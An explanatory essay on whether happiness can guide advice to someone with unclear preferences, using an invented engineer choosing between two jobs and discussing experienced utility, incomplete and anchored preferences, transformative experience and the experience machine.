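# Happiness as a standard for advising people whose preferences are unclear

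## What hedonic and preference-based standards of welfare are

Welfare, in philosophy and economics, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers more often call it "well-being". Doctors, career counsellors, financial planners and, lately, computer programs give advice meant to raise people's welfare, mostly by finding out what people prefer and helping them get it. But some people have no settled preference between their options, so an adviser needs another way to tell which option is better for them. One very old candidate is happiness. An adviser using this standard recommends whichever option will feel better to live through. Such a standard is called hedonic, from the Greek word for pleasure.

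Maya, an invented advisee, is a thirty-four-year-old engineer with two job offers. A firm in the capital, four hours by train from her friends and family, would pay her 50% more than she earns now and put her on large projects. A small practice ten minutes from her flat would pay her about her current salary for quieter work with people she already likes. After weeks of thought, she still has no settled preference.

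Maya's adviser needs a theory of welfare only to rank the two jobs by how good each would be for her. "Good for" is narrower than "good". If Maya gave a tenth of her salary to charity, the gift might be morally admirable and good for the people it reached, but whether it was good for her would remain an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes this point about a similar case. The ranking must also concern what is ultimately good for her. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) repeats the standard example of wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. An adviser who points to the bigger salary has therefore not yet given Maya a reason to choose that job.

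The ranking does not require comparing Maya's welfare with a stranger's, a comparison that has caused much of economists' difficulty with happiness. It also does not give the adviser any right to decide for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications: someone could hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life go well and still forbid all interference with how other people live. Maya's adviser may conclude that one job would be better for her, tell her so, and leave the choice to her.

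### The two accounts

On the hedonic account, a person's welfare consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Pleasure includes anything a person enjoys, such as a hard climb, a string quartet or a good dinner. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789) judged an experience chiefly by its intensity and duration. A thoroughgoing hedonist claims both that welfare consists in pleasure and that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone could accept the first claim but think pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature. Ranking Maya's jobs requires only the first claim.

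On a preference-based account, a person's welfare consists in getting what he or she prefers. Philosophers usually call such accounts desire theories, and they have had to refine them because simply counting satisfied desires gives odd results. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure but produces a strong desire for more of it every morning, with a free supply that never runs out. Counting satisfied desires implies that the addict's life is going very well. One revision gives priority to preferences about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the preference not to become an addict. But these preferences can be based on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an orphan raised by monks from infancy who may now stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays, but he has no conception of either of the other lives. Some philosophers therefore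 appeal to informed preferences, which are the preferences a person would have with full relevant information and sound reasoning.

According to the same entry, a strict desire theorist holds that people benefit only when they get something they actually want. If Maya doesn't want the capital job today, giving it to her today satisfies no desire of hers, even if she would want it once she knew everything about it. In a wider sense, preference-based accounts also include what a person would prefer if informed. An adviser will probably want this wider sense, since Maya has no actual preference.

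The two accounts often agree. If Maya wanted only enjoyable experiences, a hedonist and a preference theorist would rank her jobs identically and disagree only about why the better one was better. The rankings can differ because people also want things that are not experiences. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013) lists health, autonomy, knowledge, the fulfilment of goals and the quality of one's relationships. Maya might want to have built a bridge that will stand for a century, whether or not she enjoys building it.

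According to a third family of theories, called objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Pleasure can be on the list, so someone who defends such a theory may care about Maya's happiness without thinking it is all that matters to her welfare.

### Feeling good and judging one's life good

"Happiness" has more than one meaning. Researchers sometimes use it to mean life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of his or her life. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole these days, on a scale from 1 to 10. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to such questions and wanted to know how people feel from moment to moment. In a study of working women in Texas that Adler describes, Kahneman and his collaborators asked each woman to go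 back over her day episode by episode and rate how happy, friendly, frustrated or worried she had felt in each, on a scale from 0 to 6.

Answers to questions about moment-to-moment feeling and about life satisfaction follow somewhat different patterns. In *An Economist's Perspective*, the economist Carol Graham (2013) says earlier work has labelled moment-to-moment feeling "Benthamite". Such feeling is related to things like the quality of a person's job, their commute and the people they know. In the capital, Maya might be proud of her career but tired and lonely on most weekdays. She would then score high on life satisfaction and low on an hourly record of feeling, and no calculation would show that either score was mistaken.

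On the hedonic account, the hourly record of Maya's feelings is the measure of her welfare. Her satisfaction with her life matters only insofar as thinking about it gives her pleasure. Judging one's life as a whole means comparing it with what one wants from it, so life satisfaction is closer to a preference than to a feeling. An adviser who promises to make Maya happier should therefore be able to say whether that means better feelings from hour to hour or greater satisfaction with her life.

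### From pleasure to choice and back

Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists followed him. One of them, Francis Edgeworth, imagined an instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure, but nobody could build it. Pleasure is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe what people choose. Economists gradually began to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they inferred from choices and could often express in money. "Utility" came to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions.

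Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) tried to revive the older sense of utility in *Back to Bentham?*. They called it experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it, and called the modern sense decision utility. They wrote that economists had two standard arguments for ignoring experience. The first was that nobody can observe or measure it. They replied that felt warmth and loudness are just as private, that psychologists have measured both for decades, and that the pain people report from an electric shock rises with the current in an orderly way that is similar across people. The second argument was that nobody needs to measure experience, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices already provide all the relevant information.

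They countered that second argument with an example that the economist Paul Romer had suggested. A man with profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, so the shock evidently hurts, but by the next morning he has forgotten it, expects no shock, and does not mind which toaster he uses.

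Kahneman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of utility, and the man's two toasters show how they can differ. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, and it is sharply negative when the left-hand toaster shocks him. Total utility is instant utility added up over the whole duration of an outcome, under rules they derive from axioms. A breakfast with the left-hand toaster has less of it than an otherwise identical breakfast with the right-hand one. Remembered utility is how good or bad a past episode seems to the person looking back. The man remembers neither breakfast, so it doesn't differ between them. Predicted utility is how good or bad the person expects an outcome to feel, and he expects the same of both toasters. Decision utility, the weight an outcome has in his choices, is also equal for the two. Anyone who studied only his choices would wrongly conclude that the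 toasters were equally good for him, even though the left-hand one hurts him.

Kahneman and colleagues report experiments in which volunteers with ordinary memories chose to repeat the longer and more painful of two trials, and they suspect that the amnesic man differs less from other people than economists assume. For Maya, the total utility of the capital job would cover every hour of it, including the Sunday-evening trains. Its predicted utility is her guess, this week, at what that would be like, and its remembered utility is what she would say about the job five years later.

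Maya differs from the man with the toasters in one respect. He is indifferent, which means he ranks the two equally, whereas she may have no ranking at all.

The toaster example is a good argument against inferring welfare from uninformed choices, but it does not help us decide between the hedonic account and one based on informed preferences. A hedonist would tell the man to use the right-hand toaster. So would a defender of informed preferences, since a man who knew about the shock would surely prefer to avoid it.

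Kahneman and colleagues say early in their paper that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has first made experienced utility a relevant criterion for evaluating outcomes. They add that the set of such cases does not include all human outcomes, though it is "certainly not empty". Bentham did not need this separate judgment because he started from the value of pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues explain how to calculate total experienced utility but leave open when that total should be used. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposed two conditions for using it, that the measure of feeling should capture everything relevant in the experience and that the episode should be independent of the rest of the person's life. He could think of no episode that meets the second condition, and expressly ruled out a painful colonoscopy, one of the cases Kahneman had studied. A job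 clearly fails it too, since it changes where Maya lives and whom she meets.

If people's choices do not reliably give them the best experience, "people know what is good for them" becomes a weaker reason for leaving them alone. Kahneman and colleagues think there are sounder reasons to be careful about paternalism, including the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. Neither reason counts against giving Maya advice she can ignore.

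### Happiness as welfare, happiness as evidence

Suppose the adviser learns from engineers who have held similar posts that the local job would probably give Maya more enjoyable days. On the hedonic account, this settles which job is better for her, apart from doubts about the data, because being better off consists in having more enjoyable days. On any other account, the finding is evidence or part of the answer, and someone still has to judge how much it counts.

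Adler distinguishes two ways governments might use happiness surveys in making policy. They might treat a person's answer as evidence of how far that person's preferences are satisfied, or as a measure of the quality of that person's experience. He is sceptical of both uses. People with different preferences, who also use the rating scale differently, can give the same number, so the number is poor evidence of whether they have what they want. He calls the view that good experiences are all there is to welfare "highly controversial", and finds it more plausible to treat experience as one aspect of welfare. The first objection is weaker when an adviser uses only the advisee's own reports, which all reflect one set of wants, but it applies again when the adviser relies on what other engineers have said.

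*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that no tool measures pleasure directly, so researchers rely on proxies such as self-report. An adviser who uses happiness as evidence must therefore first infer a person's feeling from their report before inferring anything else from that feeling.

Preferences can also serve as evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake and sometimes prefer what is worse for them through false beliefs. But they defend using preferences as indicators of welfare when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, holds that welfare economists should still use preference satisfaction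 as their measure, though he allows that information about happiness is sometimes useful. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, instead explore evaluating policies by experienced utility, on the ground that people forecast their feelings badly and so form mistaken preferences.

When a person has firm preferences, an adviser can mostly avoid choosing between the two standards. If Maya had badly wanted the local job, a preference theorist would have recommended it because she wanted it, and a hedonist would have taken her wanting it as a fair sign that she would enjoy it. Without that preference, the hedonist loses one indicator among several and can still ask how the jobs would feel. The preference theorist loses the basis for ranking the jobs, and happiness cannot be evidence of a preference that does not exist. It might still be evidence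 of what Maya would prefer if she knew what the days in each job were like. If she would have no preference even then, the enjoyable days can favour the local job only if they are good for her in their own right, as all or part of her welfare.

Designers of automated advisers face the same difficulty. Gabriel and colleagues observe that some users may have no strong preferences and others may lack the words to express theirs, which makes an assistant that aims only to satisfy desires easier to steer towards a spurious objective. They want developers to be open about the conception of well-being behind a design, and they suggest that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. That would suit a user who can rank the plans after seeing them, but it may not help Maya, who has already had two options for weeks.

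## Finding out in what way a person's preferences are undefined

Maya's two offers have changed since she first saw her adviser. The capital firm has agreed to put her in its regional office, on lower pay, so that she can keep her flat and go on seeing her friends. That post, job B, pays £44,000, with a 70-minute train journey each way. The small practice has moved across town, and its post, job A, pays £38,000, with a 15-minute journey. Maya still can't decide.

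Before offering happiness as a substitute for Maya's preference, the adviser should find out why she can't decide between the jobs. She may simply lack facts. She may have an incomplete preference, meaning she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them. Her preference may be context-dependent, changing with the wording or order of the question. It may change depending on which job she takes. Or one of the jobs may be so unfamiliar that she can't form a preference until she has experienced it.

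| Condition | What the adviser can try | Would information alone cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of facts | Ask what she could find out that would settle the matter, then find it out | Yes |
| Incomplete preference | Improve one job slightly and see whether she now prefers it | No |
| Context-dependent preference | Put the same choice in other words, in another order, on another day | Usually not |
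| Preference that changes with the option taken | Ask which job she would prefer after a year in each | No, though it may reveal the problem |
| Inability to form a preference beforehand | Ask whether any description tells her what the job would be like | Not descriptions, though a trial might |

Maya may be in several of these conditions at once. The adviser should first check whether she lacks relevant facts, because lacking facts can look like most of the other conditions.

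### Missing facts

Maya might say that she could choose if she knew the price of a season ticket. This is sensible to ask, since an expensive ticket could use up most of what is left of the extra £6,000 after tax. If she rings the firm and learns that it pays its engineers' fares, she may take job B without needing further advice.

Maya could work out some facts for herself. Job B would add 110 minutes to her daily travel, or about 400 hours over 220 working days. The extra salary therefore comes to roughly £15 before tax for each extra hour of travel. If she has never done this sum, doing it may be enough for her to decide.

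No adviser can be sure that Maya has every relevant fact, and someone who believes in informed preferences can always suggest that one more would settle what she prefers. But the adviser can watch whether new facts still affect her preferences. If she has learned what she asked to know, visited both offices and done the sum, and her preferences haven't changed, ignorance is a poor explanation for why they are unclear.

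### The small-improvement test

Suppose that this is Maya's position. She might now be indifferent, with the money and the journey in perfect balance. To find out, the adviser asks her to imagine that job A pays £38,500. She likes money, so she prefers the improved job A to the original. If she was indifferent between the original job A and job B, she should now prefer the improved job A to job B. With ~ for indifference, ≻ for preference and A+ for the improved job, the reasoning is:

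If A ~ B and A+ ≻ A, then A+ ≻ B.

If Maya says that the £500 doesn't make the choice easier, she was not indifferent between the jobs. She didn't prefer either one, so her preference is incomplete. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called a similar pattern the mark of incommensurability: neither of two options is better than the other, but a third could be better than one of them and not the other.

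The test can mislead, because Maya might have a definite preference that she has not discovered and that £500 would not reveal. Similarly, someone who has no idea whether Leeds or Sheffield has more inhabitants still won't know after hearing that 500 people have just moved to Leeds, even though one of the cities is certainly bigger. The adviser should therefore deal with missing facts first, but some doubt remains even then.

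She might also be roughly indifferent and treat £500 as too small to notice. Duncan Luce (1956) gave the standard example of a row of coffee cups, each with a few more grains of sugar than the last. A drinker may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but much prefer one end of the row to the other. The test relies on indifference carrying over from one pair of options to the next, which it does not always do. The adviser can address this by raising the sum. If Maya would gladly spend a weekend filling in forms to gain £2,000, she does not regard £2,000 as negligible. If she stays undecided whether the £2,000 is added to job A or to job B, rough indifference is no longer a plausible explanation.

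By offering larger sums, the adviser can also find out how far the incompleteness extends. Maya might choose job A once it paid £42,000, with job B unchanged, and job B once it paid £49,000, with job A unchanged. She would then lack a preference for the adviser to follow only between those limits.

The gap could cost Maya money. She could accept job A at £38,500, swap it for job B, and then swap job B for job A at £38,000. She would lose £500 a year without ever having swapped a job for one she liked less. To avoid this, she has to keep her earlier options in mind and consider the sequence as a whole.

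The difference also matters for advice about happiness. If Maya were indifferent, noticing that one office was slightly friendlier would tip her preference. If her preference is incomplete, a slight gain in enjoyment may not tip it, just as the £500 did not.

### Preferences that change with the question

In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) define context as any feature of a choice that affects what a person chooses but not that person's welfare. It could be the order of the options, the weather or a passing mood. They point out that the theorist decides which features these are, and that the person choosing might disagree.

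Maya's adviser faces this problem with the travel sum. "£6,000 more a year" and "£15 for each extra hour of travel" describe the same job. If Maya chooses job A after hearing the second description, she may have learned something, or the wording may have influenced her. The adviser can show her both descriptions and ask again a few days later. If her answer stays the same, she probably learned something from the sum. If she leans towards whichever job looks better under the latest description, her preference is context-dependent.

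The classic demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem of 1981, whose results Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group of 152 people a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the option under which 400 people would certainly die. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people in them would have changed their choice with the wording. The choice was hypothetical, but Klein and colleagues (2014) found the effect again, though smaller, in a replication project covering 36 samples.

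People's preferences can be unsettled even about things they have felt for themselves. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this using an unpleasant noise and anchors, which are irrelevant numbers that shift people's judgements towards them. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 students and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then asked some whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Over nine rounds with real money, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear more noises. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40.

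Everybody knew exactly what the noise was like, and the groups' prices did not converge over further rounds. Within each group, though, the prices looked sensible. Averaged over all the groups, they rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which people relate one price to another in an orderly way but an accident may have determined where they started.

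Students in a shopping experiment also knew which of two products they liked better without knowing what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

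Later researchers have disagreed about how robust these results are. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) review the evidence in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. Bergman and colleagues found the shopping effect for five of six products among 116 Swedish undergraduates in 2010, but a similar experiment with 78 American undergraduates two years later found it for none. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) could not reproduce the noise result. The statistics blog Data Colada replied that both the anchor and the length of the noise had smaller effects, in cents, in that replication than in the original, and that the relative effect of the anchor was comparable. Yoon and colleagues then ran replications of the shopping experiment with 392 participants and found strong effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results.

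The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgement. It also finds a large average effect, even after allowing for publication bias, but weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. The shopping experiment used random numbers and real money, so its threefold differences are a poor guide to how far a stray number would move Maya, though there is much better evidence that such a number can move her at all.

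Ariely and colleagues also suggest that context-dependence and incompleteness are connected. They think a shopper probably has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine. The decision is easy when the price falls outside that range, but within it something irrelevant may tip the shopper one way, and that first choice becomes a precedent for later ones. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that the strength of an anchor depends on how the anchoring numbers overlap with the values people place on the product. If Maya's preferences are undefined across a range of several thousand pounds, a colleague's chance remark about commuting may settle them for an afternoon.

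This is a problem for the small-improvement test, because an adviser who asks about £500 is supplying an anchor. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students a different figure before each of three noises, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same figures, but those who had started with the highest still asked for more, 63 cents against 45. The adviser would therefore do well to start with a small improvement on one occasion and a large one on another. Steady answers would still not be conclusive, since Maya may just be remembering what she said last time.

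When Ariely and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with 90 students, using noises ten times as long and social security digits as the anchor, the anchor again shifted the prices. But they found no effect of the anchor when they also asked the students to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. This should encourage a hedonic adviser, because Maya may answer more dependably if asked which weekday would be more tiring than if asked what the difference is worth in pounds. However, this was one null result about one noise, and in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* the same researchers doubted that people reliably know whether even a familiar activity is pleasant for them.

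Information cures context-dependence only where the wording was hiding a fact. The students with headphones had no hidden fact left to learn.

### Preferences that change with the job

Maya might have a clear preference a year from now, but it would depend on which job she had taken. In job B she might get used to large projects and find the small practice dull. In job A she might come to value her evenings too much to spend 140 minutes a day on a train.

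*What Will Be Best for Me?* (Baumann 2018) discusses Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. Baumann stipulates that her decision will be self-confirming, meaning that she will strongly prefer whichever option she chooses. She can't decide by her future preference, because that preference depends on her decision. Saying that both options are good doesn't help either, because whichever she chose, she would think it much better than the other. Baumann adds that a choice between very different careers would serve equally well as an example.

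In other cases, whichever option a person chooses, she will prefer the other. Krister Bykvist (2010), in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?*, imagines someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that this threatens to make two attractive claims inconsistent: that a person's desires determine what is good for her, and that she must prefer what is better for her.

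Her desires can't determine one stable ranking of the two lives that she would accept whichever life she led. If marriage is better for her, she should prefer it once married, but she doesn't. If single life is better, she should prefer it once single, but she doesn't. If the two are equally good, she should be indifferent between them, but she isn't in either life.

Bykvist gives up the claim that she must prefer what is better for her. He argues that a person's feelings about a life count only if she has them while leading it. The adviser should therefore compare how much she would favour married life if she were married with how much she would favour single life if she were single. If the first is greater, marriage is better for her, even though as a wife she would rank single life above it.

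Baumann doubts that anyone can make this comparison. Even if we score states of the world from 0 for each future Simone's least preferred to 1 for her most preferred, the scores depend on the range of options she has in view, so 0.8 for the mother need not mean as much as 0.8 for the childless woman. It is also unclear how to combine each woman's satisfied and frustrated preferences into a single score for her life. Baumann thinks happiness is no easier to compare, because it depends on a person's range of experience, sophistication and standards, which also differ between the two Simones. He concludes that there is often no best option in such cases.

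That is a serious objection to hedonic advice about parenthood, but it is weaker in Maya's case unless the two jobs would change her a great deal. Whichever job she takes, she will know what a missed train and a free evening feel like, and will probably judge them by much the same standards.

To find out whether Maya's preference depends on which job she takes, the adviser can ask her to imagine being a year into each job and say whether she would swap. It would be better for Maya to ask people who hold such jobs now, though those who hated them have probably left. If she would prefer job A whichever job she held, her preference is stable and she has a good reason to take job A. If her preference would change with the job, she has learned what her problem is, but more facts about either job will not tell her which future preference to follow.

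### Jobs she cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) argues that people cannot make an ordinary rational choice about whether to have certain experiences. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person has to go through it to know what it is like, and tasting durian for the first time is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person most cares about. Paul thinks having a first child is typically both, and she compares it with a one-time chance to become a vampire.

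Her argument starts from the usual account of rational choice, on which a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and weights that value by the outcome's probability. If an outcome matters to them because of what it will be like to live through, they need some grasp of what it will be like in order to value it. Before a transformative experience they have no such grasp, so they can't assign the value or choose rationally in the usual way on the basis of what the outcome will be like.

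The main reply is that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) defend this view in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Someone who has never tasted durian has a fair idea of whether to order it if they learn that nine in ten people with similar tastes loathe it. Prospective parents can likewise ask people who have children, though they need to allow for how much parents differ.

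Paul objects that a person who decided about parenthood on such evidence alone would be setting aside her own perspective on her future. She suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover the new life, whatever it is like. The reply seems right on a narrower point, that other people's reports can tell Maya something about how good an experience would be for her. An adviser who passes them on leaves her free to decide how much to trust them, though she may still feel that she doesn't know what she is choosing.

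Ordinary ignorance can be cured by telling a person the missing fact, but someone who can't imagine an experience may need to have it, even after hearing everything that words can convey. The adviser can ask Maya which part of each job she finds hardest to picture. She has sat on trains and worked in offices, so the part she can't picture is probably small, and a trial may be enough to fill the gap. For example, she could make the 70-minute journey at seven in the morning for a week. A person can't run a trial like this before becoming a parent or accepting a vampire's offer.

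### Undecided about jobs, decided about aims

Whatever the diagnosis, it concerns Maya's preference between two jobs. She may still be firm about what she wants from either of them. She may want an enjoyable life above all, or she may be determined to send her father £300 a month, which she could manage on £44,000 but not on £38,000.

If she is determined to support her father, the adviser can recommend job B without asking which job would feel better. This advice would follow her preferences but might not concern her own welfare, since she may want the money to reach him for his sake. A hedonist could agree that she should take job B and still hold that job A would be better for her.

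If Maya wants an enjoyable life above all, the adviser should compare how the two jobs would feel from day to day, as a hedonist would. But the adviser would do so because Maya wants enjoyment, so this advice is also based on her preferences. It would lose its basis if she came to care more about building bridges. The hedonist's verdict on her welfare would change only if her new ambition altered how much she enjoyed each job.

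Many people have both aims but haven't decided how much enjoyment they would give up for a parent. Their preference is then incomplete at the level of aims, and the adviser can repeat the small-improvement test at that level, using £50 more a month for her father instead of £500 more in salary.

The adviser can also ask Maya whether she would choose job A if it turned out to give her clearly more enjoyable weeks. If she says yes, she was missing a fact after all, namely which job she would enjoy more, and the adviser can help her find out without taking a view on what welfare is. If she says no, and none of her other aims decides between the jobs, an adviser who still favours job A can defend that only by appealing to the value of enjoyment itself.

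## Deciding whether happiness can count as the person's good

Suppose that Maya has every fact she asked for and still has an incomplete preference between the two jobs. Engineers who have held similar posts tell her adviser that job A, the one with the short journey, would probably give her more enjoyable weeks. Maya can't say whether this ought to decide the matter. Her adviser might reason as follows:

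1. To tell Maya which job is better for her, an adviser needs a ranking of the jobs.
2. Maya's preferences do not rank them.
3. Facts about how the jobs would feel to live through do rank them.
4. So the adviser should recommend the job that would feel better.

### The gap in the argument

The conclusion doesn't follow. The alphabetical order of the firms' names also ranks the jobs, but it gives an adviser no reason to recommend one to Maya, even if she has no preference. The argument also needs the premise that a job is better for Maya, at least in one respect, if it feels better to live through. An adviser who accepts this premise should consider her enjoyment even when she has firm preferences. If she has no preference, the adviser only has less to weigh against her enjoyment.

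The first premise is doubtful too. An adviser can help Maya without ranking the jobs, by explaining how they differ and telling her that she may reasonably take either. On a preference-based account, there may be nothing more to say. If Maya's preference would be incomplete even if she were informed, then neither job is better for her and they aren't equally good either, so there is no ranking for facts about happiness to reveal. A hedonist ranks the jobs by enjoyment whatever Maya prefers, and so doesn't need the second premise. The argument therefore matters mainly to advisers whose view of welfare lies between these two.

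One such adviser might put preferences first and consider happiness only when a person has none. Under this rule, a slight change in preference can have an oddly large effect. Suppose Maya would enjoy job A far more than job B. While she has no preference, her enjoyment decides the question. If she then came to prefer job B very slightly, her enjoyment would stop counting altogether, although neither job had changed. The adviser can avoid this jump by always giving enjoyment some weight. A large difference in enjoyment might then outweigh a faint preference for job B, but usually not a strong, well-informed one.

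But even if enjoyment has some weight, slightly pleasanter weeks might not settle which job is better for Maya, just as an extra £500 did not settle her choice. Enjoyment can settle it only if one job is much more enjoyable, or if the jobs are roughly equal in everything else that matters.

### Three reasons to use happiness

Happiness is an attractive standard partly because it depends less than preference does on how somebody words a question. Maya's preference may change depending on whether the adviser describes job B as paying £6,000 more a year or £15 for each extra hour of travel, but the train will be just as crowded and she will probably be just as tired. Similarly, the students in the noise experiment all heard the same scream, but the amount of money they asked for depended on an irrelevant number.

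This advantage is limited because people's reports of their feelings can change with the wording of the question, and how they describe an experience can change the feeling itself. If Maya comes to think of the journey as her reading time, she may enjoy it more. But she would live with that description for years, so the adviser has more reason to consider it than the wording of a single question.

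Happiness also offers one measure for comparing the different people Maya might become. If she would come to prefer whichever job she took, her possible future preferences would conflict. An adviser can instead ask how much she would enjoy each job while doing it. Baumann's doubt about comparing the happiness of very different future selves applies less here because Maya's two jobs are so alike.

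In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) describes a related reply that hedonists can make to the natural thought that treating people well means respecting what they want. The reply is that a person contains several selves with different responses at different times, and the one in control of a decision is not the only one who counts. The Maya who signs the contract is deciding for a Maya who will stand on a platform in February. Tomasik adds that liking and wanting seem to be separate systems in the brain, so someone might want more electrical brain stimulation without enjoying it. However, he leans towards idealised preferences in the end, and warns that outsiders who second-guess a person's introspection could easily be less accurate than the person.

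The best reason to count happiness as part of a person's good is that nearly every theory of welfare gives pleasure some weight. Hedonists give it all the weight, most objective lists include it, and preference theorists count it because most people want to enjoy their lives. An adviser can therefore hold that a more enjoyable job is better for Maya, other things being equal, without first settling what welfare is. But Job B offers more money and larger projects, and even theorists who value pleasure disagree about how much of it those benefits are worth.

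### The experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasure isn't all that matters is the philosopher Robert Nozick's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, everybody else may use one, and people forget that they ever plugged in.

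If only experience matters to welfare, almost anyone should be better off plugging into Nozick's imagined experience machine, which would give them whatever experiences they wanted. Most people say they would refuse. Nozick took this to show that people value more than how their lives feel from the inside. Most people's desire for contact with reality doesn't prove that such contact is good for them, so the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse because contact with reality is good for them in itself.

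That inference is weaker if other explanations for refusing the machine are plausible. Some people may refuse because they don't trust the machine or because their children need them. Others may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students chose reality when given Nozick's scenario. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, such as that the machine might go wrong.

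In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested status quo bias by telling students that they had been living in an experience machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave it, instead of asking whether they wanted to enter one. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that in one version, where the students' real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. In another, where they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to stay.

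In the Monaco case, life outside the machine would be both real and very pleasant, so someone who cared about reality and pleasure should have chosen to leave, but half the students chose to stay. De Brigard suggests that people dislike giving up the life they know, whether it is real or simulated. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also discusses aversion to risk as an influence on these choices.

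But twenty-four students is a small group. Rowland points out that reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because the machine becomes the status quo and the bias then favours it. Basil Smith (2011) objected that the students might have had a good reason to stay, since leaving meant losing everyone they knew. If so, their choice may not show status quo bias.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by describing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked students what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and everyone else. Of the roughly 80 who read this version, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who did so in Nozick's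 original scenario.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) also tested intermediate versions to see where the difference came from. Support for the machine rose by about 16 percentage points when he removed distracting features of Nozick's story, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by another 12 when the stranger had already divided his life between the machine and reality. With a sample of this size, 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Weijers concluded only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that welfare depends on experience alone.

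Still, 45% of the students thought that reality would be better for Boris even though he could expect far more pleasure in the machine, which does seem awkward for a strict hedonist. Rowland suggests that many people think both pleasure and reality are good for them, and that enough pleasure can outweigh reality. To test this, he rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

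The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study severely flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem seems to be that when two lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is 99% confident in hedonism should choose the real one, because they give up no pleasure and the real life might be better. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

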